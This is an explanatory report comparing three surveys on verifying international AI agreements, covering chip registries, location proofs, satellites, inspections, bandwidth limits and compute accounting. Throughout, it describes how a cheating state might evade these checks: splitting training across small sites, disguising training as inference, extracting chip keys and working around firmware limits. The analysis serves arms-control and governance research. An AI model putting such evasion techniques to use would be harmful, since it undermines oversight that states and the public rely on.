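# Three surveys of how to verify international AI agreements, 2024–2025

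## What are the three surveys, and what does it mean to verify an AI agreement?

Verification is any process that lets one party to an agreement judge whether another is complying. Examples include inspectors counting missiles on a base and analysts studying satellite images of a shipyard. In recent years researchers have asked how governments could verify agreements on artificial intelligence. If the United States and China agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size, for example, each would need a way to tell whether the other was complying.

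Between August 2024 and July 2025, three groups surveyed ways to verify international AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is a short paper that covers ten methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is much longer. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that powerful AI, built under present conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the longest and comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. It considers a wider range of agreements, including some that involve no limits on AI.

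Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the state that tries to show its compliance and "Verifier" for the state or institution that checks it. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. Some methods, such as satellites, work without the Prover's consent, and arms-control negotiators call these national technical means. Others need the Prover's cooperation, such as giving access to a site, handing over records or installing a device.

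All three groups assume that the Prover may cheat. Scher and Thiergart picture a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification and enforcement to make a violation many times more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden project take more than 100 times as long. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that they would very probably reveal cheating before the cheater gained a meaningful advantage.

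### Why states may refuse a deal they cannot check

The basic argument comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two states would both rather hold back together than race each other, but each would do best by racing while the other holds back. If neither can see what the other is doing, each has reason to race, and they end up with an outcome both dislike.

Repetition can rescue cooperation, provided that cheating comes to light. Harack and colleagues make this point in words, and the standard algebra behind it is short. Say a state gets R in each period when both comply, T when it alone cheats, and P when both race, with T larger than R and R larger than P. The other state discovers the cheating after k periods and races from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. Complying then pays at least as well as cheating only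 if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual textbook payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is one half. A fairly patient state, with δ at 0.9, will comply if the other side would detect cheating within six periods, but will cheat if detection takes seven. If cheating is never detected, the left-hand side shrinks to zero and the state will cheat however patient it is. Faster detection therefore has much the same effect as greater patience.

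The formula leaves out the cost of checking. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development in which cooperation is possible only when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Gan also found that the problem gets harder as the pause goes on, because growing computing power lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier in less time, which gives the other side less time to respond.

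Detecting violations matters here only because it leads to a response. All three surveys mostly set enforcement aside, so even a perfect version of their schemes would address only the detection half of the dilemma.

Harack and colleagues support the argument with the history of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Until then, each side had verified nuclear arms agreements on its own. Years of technical work produced new ways to verify missiles, which widened what negotiators could realistically propose, and the INF Treaty sent inspectors to sensitive sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring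 the neutrons their warheads gave off. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told the Senate in 1988 that "absolute, 100 percent verification" did not exist, but that the treaty's layers of procedures were enough.

States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues explain this partly by the great powers' view that biological weapons had less military value than chemical and nuclear ones, which led them to think it unlikely that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. Inspectors would also have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

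Together, the cases suggest that states insist on more verification when a hidden breach could do them more harm. AI may have great strategic value, so Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand a high degree of certainty before signing any important agreement.

That seems right, but three cases cannot separate the effect of verification from that of politics. The INF Treaty also needed a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, willing to let American inspectors in. Harack and colleagues themselves mention a more pessimistic reading of the record, in which states have never accepted a significant limit on an important military technology unless they had a substitute. The powers that gave up chemical and biological weapons still had nuclear ones. If governments decide that AI has no substitute, good verification may be necessary for a deal but far from sufficient.

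### Chips, FLOP and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models. Scher and Thiergart give NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPU as examples. Companies install these chips, often by the thousand, in data centers, which are buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, but probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. Researchers use "compute" to mean both this hardware and the amount of calculation it does.

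They count that calculation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. If 10,000 H100s sustain 40 percent of that rate, they need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

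An agreement could cap compute in FLOP, which restricts the size of a training run, or in FLOP/s, which restricts the size of a facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a newer classification of verification methods, defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Wasil and colleagues consider both unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers as violations.

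Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Most chips that can do inference can also train models, which makes a Verifier's job much harder. A government can declare 10,000 chips, show them to inspectors, and claim that they are used only to answer customers' questions, but the inspectors can't tell whether that is true by counting the chips.

Distributed training makes large training runs harder to detect. Developers can split one run across several data centers, so the 10,000 chips in the example could sit in twenty buildings with 500 chips in each. If the connections between the buildings are good enough, the run still takes about 29 days, and no single site stands out. Google has already trained one of its Gemini models across multiple data centers. It is less certain how well this would work for a state trying to hide a run, but Harack and colleagues assume that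 splitting the run loses little efficiency, because a verification plan that works under this assumption will also work if the loss is greater.

### Why the surveys start from hardware

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another. A state can show a Verifier that it has locked up a dataset, but it can hardly show that no copy exists elsewhere. Algorithms are even harder to control because researchers remember them, so a state would have to control the researchers too.

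Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count and guard them, and each chip can be used in only one place at a time. They are also extremely hard to make. Scher and Thiergart note that cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their manufacture. A state that wanted a secret supply would have to smuggle chips or reproduce some of the most difficult industrial processes in the world.

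Counting chips also helps with an old problem in verification, that it is much easier to prove a thing exists than to prove it does not. A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by setting one off. To prove that it has no hidden AI project, it would have to account for everywhere such a project might be. A known total makes this manageable, though no comparable method works for ideas. If a Verifier knows how many chips exist and can confirm what most of them are doing, the remainder limits what a secret project could achieve.

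The three groups rely on this reasoning to different degrees. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory onward. Wasil and colleagues put more weight on finding the buildings and include methods that have little to do with hardware, such as interviews with employees. Harack and colleagues focus their main proposals on the computations run on the chips.

All of them have the same weaknesses. NVIDIA alone shipped about 3.76 million data-center processors in 2023, according to an industry count that Harack and colleagues cite, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where existing chips had gone. The best gaming processors are nearly as powerful as AI chips, so deciding what counts as an AI chip is partly a political choice. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same hardware, so a threshold that looks safe one year may be too high a few years later.

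### Who wrote the surveys, and how

Wasil, Tom Reed, Jack William Miller and Peter Barnett posted *Verification methods for international AI agreements* to the preprint server arXiv on 28 August 2024 and revised it on 4 November. The paper, about 17 pages long, was also on the programme of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. It draws on the literature on AI governance and on treaties in other fields, and on informal interviews with experts. It sorts verification methods into those a Verifier can use without any access, those that require permission to enter a site, and those that require rules about how manufacturers build the hardware.

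Scher and Thiergart dated their report November 2024, but it didn't appear on arXiv until June 2025. It is more than 140 pages long, including its appendix. Scher did most of the writing and analysis, and Thiergart led the research. In March 2026 the institute published a plain-language version, MIRI's *Summary*. Both versions are organized by the policy goal a Verifier wants to check: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, or whether tests of a model are genuine.

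The Oxford report, dated 3 July 2025, has 27 authors and is 171 pages long. It draws on literature from several disciplines, including cryptography and international relations, and on informal conversations with people who work in those fields. It classifies verification by type of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI outright, because different agreements require different things of a Verifier. Because it has so many authors, it includes a note that no author necessarily agrees with every claim.

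The three groups' judgments about what would work, and how soon, are informed estimates based on wide reading and conversations with others. None of the groups built a verification system and tried to cheat it. Wasil and colleagues write that their paper should not be taken as a comprehensive overview, and Harack and colleagues call their survey of mechanisms "broad but not exhaustive". Scher and Thiergart estimate a development time for nearly every mechanism but say they have low confidence in most of these figures, which they describe as quick and preliminary. The field was so young that in mid-2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper that proposes one piece of verification hardware, still described AI verification as a research agenda that had recently emerged.

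The surveys are also less separate than their title pages suggest. Scher is a co-author of the Oxford report. Harack and colleagues give three reasons for their assumption about distributed training, one of which is that Scher and Thiergart's calculations made it hard to rule out. Barnett signed the Wasil paper as "Independent", but had joined MIRI in December 2022, according to the institute's *Peter Barnett* profile. MIRI's *april 2024 newsletter* (2024), published four months before the paper, announced a new technical governance team whose only two members were Thiergart and Barnett. Scher joined it in July.

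In their acknowledgements, Scher and Thiergart thank Barnett and Reed from the Wasil paper, and Harack and Ben Bucknall from what became the Oxford team. All three groups thank Mauricio Baker, who was writing his own verification report. All three also draw on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed that chips keep records that inspectors could check against a declared training run. Harack and colleagues name that scheme as the main inspiration for much of their report.

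None of this is improper, and it was probably unavoidable in a field with so few specialists. But when all three surveys favour the same approach, readers should not count that as three independent findings, because it is the shared view of one small circle of researchers, several of whom had read each other's drafts.

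## What did Wasil and colleagues find about detecting hidden data centers and training runs?

Wasil and colleagues look for ways to detect two violations by states. The first is building or operating a data center that breaks agreed limits on size, number or location. The second is carrying out a forbidden training run, possibly in a data center that inspectors already know about. They include only methods that could directly reveal one of these violations while the state tries to hide it. Ideally, a method would also give early and reliable warning.

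Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods into national technical means, access-dependent methods and hardware-dependent methods, according to whose agreement a Verifier needs. In general, the methods that need no permission are good at finding data center buildings, but learning what the chips inside are doing requires access or special hardware.

### Looking for data centers from above

Remote sensing means searching for data centers with satellites and aircraft. Ordinary images show buildings and their cooling units, and infrared images show the heat from thousands of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections. The main weakness is that a state can put a site underground or disguise it. Scher and Thiergart, who would rather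 track chips than look for buildings, also doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

In 2024 the case for this method rested mostly on precedent. There is now considerable practical evidence, much of it in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute compiles its public database of AI data centers. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They generally look for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together rule out most warehouses and factories.

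The researchers also use a site's cooling equipment to estimate its size. From the type, number and dimensions of the units, they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then how much power the computers draw, and then how many chips there are. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

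By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. That is impressive for a group that works mostly from public sources, but the companies it studied were not hiding. They filed for permits and often announced their plans, and most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments typically put permits online. Epoch AI acknowledges that the database may miss many sites below 100 MW, and that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when the researchers have measured a site well, they often do not know who is using it.

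According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, and detection gets much harder below that. One automated classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A 10 MW site needs industrial cooling that looks odd on a building of its size. At 1 MW the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state were trying to hide one, analysts could not fully rule out even a site with 100,000 H100s, though hiding it would be difficult.

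Whether remote sensing is good enough depends on the cap on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak rate would need almost eight years to exceed the highest limit but only three days to exceed the lowest. A thousand could exceed the lowest in a month, from a building that satellites would probably miss. Remote sensing can therefore help a lot in verifying a high cap, at least if a state does not split its run across many sites, but very little in verifying a low one.

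Satellite images would also reveal the largest sites early. These sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the cleared land is visible at the start of that period. There would be no such warning if a state moved chips into an existing building.

### From electricity to FLOP

Energy monitoring relies on the fairly predictable rate at which chips turn electricity into calculation. A Verifier could obtain data about the grid through espionage or use devices to measure it. Wasil and colleagues describe the conversion from energy to FLOP only in words, but a simple illustration shows how it works. Suppose a site draws 20 MW and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Suppose also that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, which is 40 percent of an H100's peak. Then the site has

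20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300 chips,

which together do

14,300 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the site could do

5.7 × 10¹⁸ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2024. If an agreement set its cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, the Verifier could conclude that this site had not come close to breaking it in those 90 days. But the Verifier needs to know which chips the site uses, because newer chips that do twice as much calculation per watt would double the bound.

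A more serious problem is that the calculation shows only what a site could have done, and gives the same result for training as for inference. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a known data center might reveal a hidden training run by using more energy than its reported activity would explain. But a state could account for that energy by reporting heavy inference.

Energy use is also an unreliable way to find unknown sites. Wasil and colleagues call the method plausible in theory but unproven in practice, and *How to Catch a GPU* supports their assessment. A steady load of 10 MW could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States.

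### Informants, customs records and money

Whistleblowers are the only national technical means on the list that could directly report an ongoing forbidden training run. They can also reveal hidden data centers. Baker's report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), adds that whistleblower programs could work even if a state split its AI development across fairly small clusters, a case where satellites fail. But informants may be wrong, know only part of the story, or be too frightened to speak.

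Wasil and colleagues cite the American program that rewards people who report securities fraud with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. The comparison holds only partly, because the American government protects the informants it pays, while an engineer in a secret state project would be informing on the government that controls the police. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that the Verifier regularly interview employees in person, though this would require the state's cooperation.

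Customs data can show a sudden surge in imports of AI chips that a country's declared data centers do not explain. Financial intelligence can reveal the same build-up when banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Both can point to an unauthorized data center, but they reveal little about training. Customs records are least useful against a state that makes its own chips. Financial records are limited by bank secrecy, many purchases of the same equipment are legitimate, and a determined buyer can hide behind shell companies.

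### Sending inspectors in

Inspectors at a data center can match the chips' identifiers to a declared inventory, add up the site's computing power and look for signs of tampering. These checks provide strong evidence about the size of the site. To detect a forbidden training run, inspectors would probably also need chips that keep logs of their activity. Inspections are costly and intrusive, and a host with advance notice may have time to hide things. Permanent on-site inspectors or short-notice visits could reduce that problem.

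At a chip factory, inspectors can estimate the maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, and check that sample chips contain any agreed monitoring features. These inspections help the Verifier work out how many chips to account for using the other methods, but don't by themselves reveal a hidden data center or training run. It is hard to find inspectors who understand the process well enough to notice a violation and whom the manufacturer will trust with its secrets. Inspectors at an AI developer would review code and training records and interview staff, which could reveal an unauthorized run. But developers can change or hide software quickly, and a state could give the work to an organization not registered as an AI developer.

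The main precedent for data center visits is New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and Russia had only 35 sites to inspect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Inspecting them at the same rate would take roughly 170 to 680 visits a year. Counting is also less informative in a data center, because it doesn't show what the chips have been used for, whereas an accurate count of warheads is enough to check whether a state is within its limit.

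The New START inspections had already stopped when Wasil and colleagues offered them as a model. The United States and Russia paused them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended them in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Liang and Kimball's *New START on the Brink* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia promised to respect the old limits as long as the United States did, while the United States called for a "modernized" treaty, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

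More encouragingly, in January 2025, more than four years after inspections stopped, the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. But the United States had years of earlier inspections to build on, and nobody has a comparable baseline for AI chips.

IAEA seals are a closer match. Inspectors fix a numbered, tamper-evident seal to a container of nuclear material or a piece of equipment, and later check whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, with a core group of some 275 inspectors covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, so the scale looks manageable for large data centers. Seals could show that nobody had moved a rack of chips or switched a closed cluster back on, but not what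 a working cluster was computing. They also help only while inspectors can return to check them. After the military attacks on Iran in 2025, inspectors lost access to most of its declared nuclear facilities, and the IAEA (2025) warned that its ability to vouch for Iran's declared material was at growing risk.

### Checks built into the chips

The two hardware-dependent methods would automate some of this detection. With chip location tracking, each advanced chip reports its approximate location, which could expose an undeclared data center. With chip-based reporting, firmware and drivers (the low-level software that runs a chip) raise an alarm when they detect a forbidden use, such as connecting too many chips or running a banned operation. The alarm could directly reveal an unauthorized training run. Both methods need chipmakers' cooperation, and chip owners may tamper with the mechanism.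 Both also miss advanced chips already in circulation, unless those can be retrofitted.

The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is a set of gaming graphics cards NVIDIA sold in 2021, which detected when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed the mining. The cards showed that firmware can recognise at least one kind of work, but the limit did not last. NVIDIA admitted that one of its own drivers had removed it by mistake, as quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. After about a year, outsiders had completely bypassed it on a later card, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. A crash in cryptocurrency prices and a change to Ethereum itself eventually stopped the mining, as TechPowerUp (2022) recounts.

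A similar limit would be harder to make work for AI. Ethereum miners repeat one known calculation, whereas AI training and inference share most of their arithmetic, and developers can write either in many ways. A government would also have far more resources than the people who beat NVIDIA's limit. NVIDIA's example shows that the idea can work technically, but also gives reason for caution about relying on it against a state.

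### Combining the methods

Wasil and colleagues expect detection to require several methods. They compare a good scheme to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. For each method, they list its gaps and other methods that could fill them. If a state hides a building from satellites, the building's power consumption may still reveal it. If a state makes its own chips, there are no import records to check, but inspectors can check the output of its factories. A whistleblower's claim is hard to trust alone, but inspectors can use it to decide where to go and what to look for.

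Combining methods works best if they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss a hidden site 30 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But a state that hides a building will probably also disguise its power supply and keep its staff small. The methods would then tend to fail together, and the true figure could be much closer to 30 percent. The paper doesn't estimate how often this would happen, which makes the combined scheme hard to judge.

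The methods also differ in how much research they still need. Whistleblowers, customs data, financial intelligence and satellites need the least because governments already use them, so governments could start looking for hidden data centers now. Inspections and energy monitoring need more. Inspectors have the expertise but do not yet know what standards to enforce, and researchers have done little to connect energy use with training. The two hardware methods need the most, including the one that could directly flag a forbidden training run.

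Wasil and colleagues list ten methods in the text, but a figure caption gives the total as twelve. The table of gaps also has twelve rows, because it splits chip-based reporting in two and adds national intelligence services. The row on intelligence services is relevant to one reader's online objection that states have far more ways to spy on each other than the list includes, such as bribing officials. The main text mentions espionage only in passing, as a way to get data about the power grid, but in the table Wasil and colleagues expect intelligence services to use human sources and intercepted communications to find sites that satellites miss.

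They also note that governments often classify their sources, which makes intelligence a poor basis for open discussion in an international forum and is a real obstacle for an international inspectorate. But a government deciding whether to trust a rival has to convince only itself, so for that purpose the objection that espionage deserves more than a row in a table seems right.

Wasil and colleagues leave several other problems to later work. They say little about enforcement beyond that small-scale chip smuggling should bring a milder response than a forbidden training run. They do not examine how to detect forbidden inference, so their methods would be of limited help with an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear systems or to stop AI from doing AI research. They also do not explain how a Verifier could confirm that developers had carried out the safety tests that an agreement required.

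## How does the MIRI report propose to check where AI chips are and what they do?

Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the world's AI chips and then checking that nobody is using them for a large training run. They assume that world leaders want a deal badly enough to act with the kind of political will the United States had after the September 11 attacks.

The MIRI report aims to make cheating about a hundred times more expensive because it is concerned with states that have billions of dollars to spend. A workaround that makes training 20 or 30 percent more expensive might put off a company, but a state could easily afford it.

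### Why follow the chips

Suppose a state spreads a training run on 100,000 H100s over 20 sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably too little to reveal a secret data center. A search for data centers would also turn up many that aren't used for AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity. Some of these data centers run governments' classified networks, so states would be reluctant to let inspectors in.

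AI chips come from few factories, so inspectors could register each one where it is made and track it to its data center. This would miss the millions of chips that have already left the factory. Scher and Thiergart expect self-reporting, company records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find a significant fraction of them, but a state that hid a large stock before the agreement began could still have a head start.

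### Locating a chip

In the simplest approach, which is possible now, states would declare their AI chips, and a central registry would record who owns each one and where it is. Inspectors would visit the data centers to check a random sample, and cameras would show whether anyone removes chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year, but only if they let foreign inspectors in.

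Alternatively, a chip could prove its location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. Several servers can narrow down the area. A cheater can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take two to four years.

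The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. If engineers extract the key, they can load it into an ordinary computer in another country and have that computer respond in the chip's place. H100s already have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys are safe from a state that can take the chip apart. Designing and testing more secure chips would probably take at least two years, and the new chips would need more than another year to make up most of the world's computing power.

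American lawmakers are considering location checks too, but to stop smugglers from taking chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some safeguard that reveals illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. In mid-November 2026 the bill had not become law. It was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defense act.

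Even if the Chip Security Act passes, chips may not have to report their location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would allow periodic on-site audits as an alternative, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. The requirement applies only to chips in foreign countries, so it would give China no information about American data centers.

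### Checking what a chip has done

One way to check what chips have been doing is to re-run part of a training run. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). The Verifier chooses two checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the result matches the second checkpoint, the developer probably did that part of the run as declared.

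A few random checks can be enough. For example, if a developer faked 5 percent of the stretches, 60 random checks would catch at least one fake about 95 percent of the time.

A developer could also disguise a large run as several small ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that every run start from random numbers that the Verifier can reproduce. Chips could save occasional snapshots of their memory, which would help show that the transcript matches what the hardware ran, but it is unclear whether a developer could invent a false transcript that fits the same snapshots. Re-running also exposes the developer's code and model, so it requires a neutral data center that both sides trust to keep secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that creating such a data center would take one to six years.

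A less intrusive option is to measure power use and network traffic from outside the chip. On their own, these signals are easy to fake. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips run at 40 percent of their capacity during training and 20 percent during inference. A cheater could disguise training as inference by slowing it to 20 percent. This would double the time or the number of chips needed, which a determined state might accept.

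The measurements would be more useful if inspectors could briefly read the code. They would watch the data center run an approved job, record its pattern of power and traffic, and then leave. If the pattern later changed, they could ask to see the code again. Earlier studies identified computing jobs from such patterns, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool the researchers.

Another possibility is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In the version that Scher and Thiergart consider most promising for the near term, engineers put an AI chip and a small secure processor in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared transcript, or control which other chips it can communicate with. The processor can be much slower than the AI chip, which makes it easier to design, and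 engineers could add it to existing chips. But each side would have to be convinced that nobody had built in a secret way around it.

Some companies sell chips specialized for inference, and the market for them has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient for training, but MIRI warned in March 2026 that a determined state might manage to train AI on them anyway. Chips for a treaty would have to be designed to be bad at training.

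### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart give the most detail on a method that requires neither the developer's code nor new AI chips. Engineers would divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips. Data would move at full speed within each pod, but network equipment would strictly limit the flow in and out. Inspectors, aided by cameras, would check that nobody had changed the equipment or added a hidden connection.

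The method works because inference needs little communication between pods. Scher and Thiergart's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A pod running this model can read about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At 17 bits per token, it needs to receive only 85 kilobytes per second.

In ordinary large-scale training, each pod has a copy of the model and learns from different data. After every step, it sends out a proposed correction to each parameter and receives the average of all the pods' corrections. With 16 bits per parameter, this comes to about 810 gigabytes in each direction. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs

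810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s,

or about 1.5 million times as much as for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 KB/s. Text inference would fit within it, but a single exchange in ordinary training would take 75 days.

A cheating state would use distributed training methods designed for slow connections, in which pods exchange corrections less often and compress them first. Scher and Thiergart assume that each of these two changes reduces the traffic a hundredfold, so a pod needs 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). At the limit of 125 KB/s, an exchange that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours, making the run about 100 times slower, which only just meets their standard.

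If developers reduced the traffic by another factor of ten, the same limit would slow them only tenfold. Inspectors could tighten the limit, but inference already needs 85 of the 125 KB/s. Compressing the text would let them tighten it further. Scher and Thiergart think a token could probably be compressed to less than one bit, so inference would need only about 5 KB/s. Disguised training would then need about 2,600 times as much bandwidth as inference. They think better distributed training is unlikely to close this gap completely.

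That forecast rests on limited evidence. In one cited experiment, pods trained for 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, but the model had only 150 million parameters. A later test with 1.1 billion parameters gave slightly worse results with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. The evidence for hundredfold compression comes from fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model that is already trained. None of these experiments combined the two savings on a model the size of Llama, so the true figure could be well above or below 13.1 MB/s. Google trained Gemini across several data centers on a much larger scale, but it used fast connections.

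A state could also give each pod different layers of one very deep model. The pods would exchange the intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with a hundredfold saving, such a model could process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

A change in training methods could be harder to deal with. If models learn mainly from text that other models generate, most of the computation in a training run could be inference, which the limit allows. Tightening the limit enough to solve this problem would also slow permitted work.

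The limits would also restrict some legitimate uses, such as generating images and video. A pod would need 75 days to load Llama, so Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally allowing a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these connections to exchange corrections. But each pod would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps in between, compared with 500 in the experiment above, so the training would probably work badly.

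In Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates for the main methods, "high" means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that some invention is needed, probably less than a year's work for 200 experts.

| Method | Technical feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, inspections and cameras | High | Under 1 year |
| Location from response times | High | 2–4 years |
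| Partial re-running | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Power and network signatures | High | Under 2 years |
| Bandwidth limits | High | Under 2 years |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting combines the results of these methods. A data center operator tries to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a forbidden run. An illustration shows how much the operator would have to verify. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes

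10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for about 4 percent of them, too few remain for the run. Ten such sites have 72 million chip-hours, so a state that controls all ten must account for more than 90 percent to rule out the run. With a hundred sites, it must account for 99 percent.

The share of chip-hours that must be verified also depends on the length of the period. Over 60 days, the single site would have to verify more than half of its chip-hours, because a cheater could spread the run over two months. Compute accounting is therefore much easier for one company with one data center than for a large country over a year.

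Chips also do more calculation than a training run requires, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cheater could claim to have done this redundant work and use the time for something else.

In the ten-site example, suppose the state has verified 65 million chip-hours, but a third of that time was actually free for other work. Those nearly 22 million chip-hours would be enough for three forbidden runs. Bandwidth limits avoid this problem because they restrict what a pod can do, whatever its operator declares. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a year for compute accounting seems to cover only the bookkeeping, since some of the methods that supply the evidence would take longer.

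### Testing models, and what access can replace

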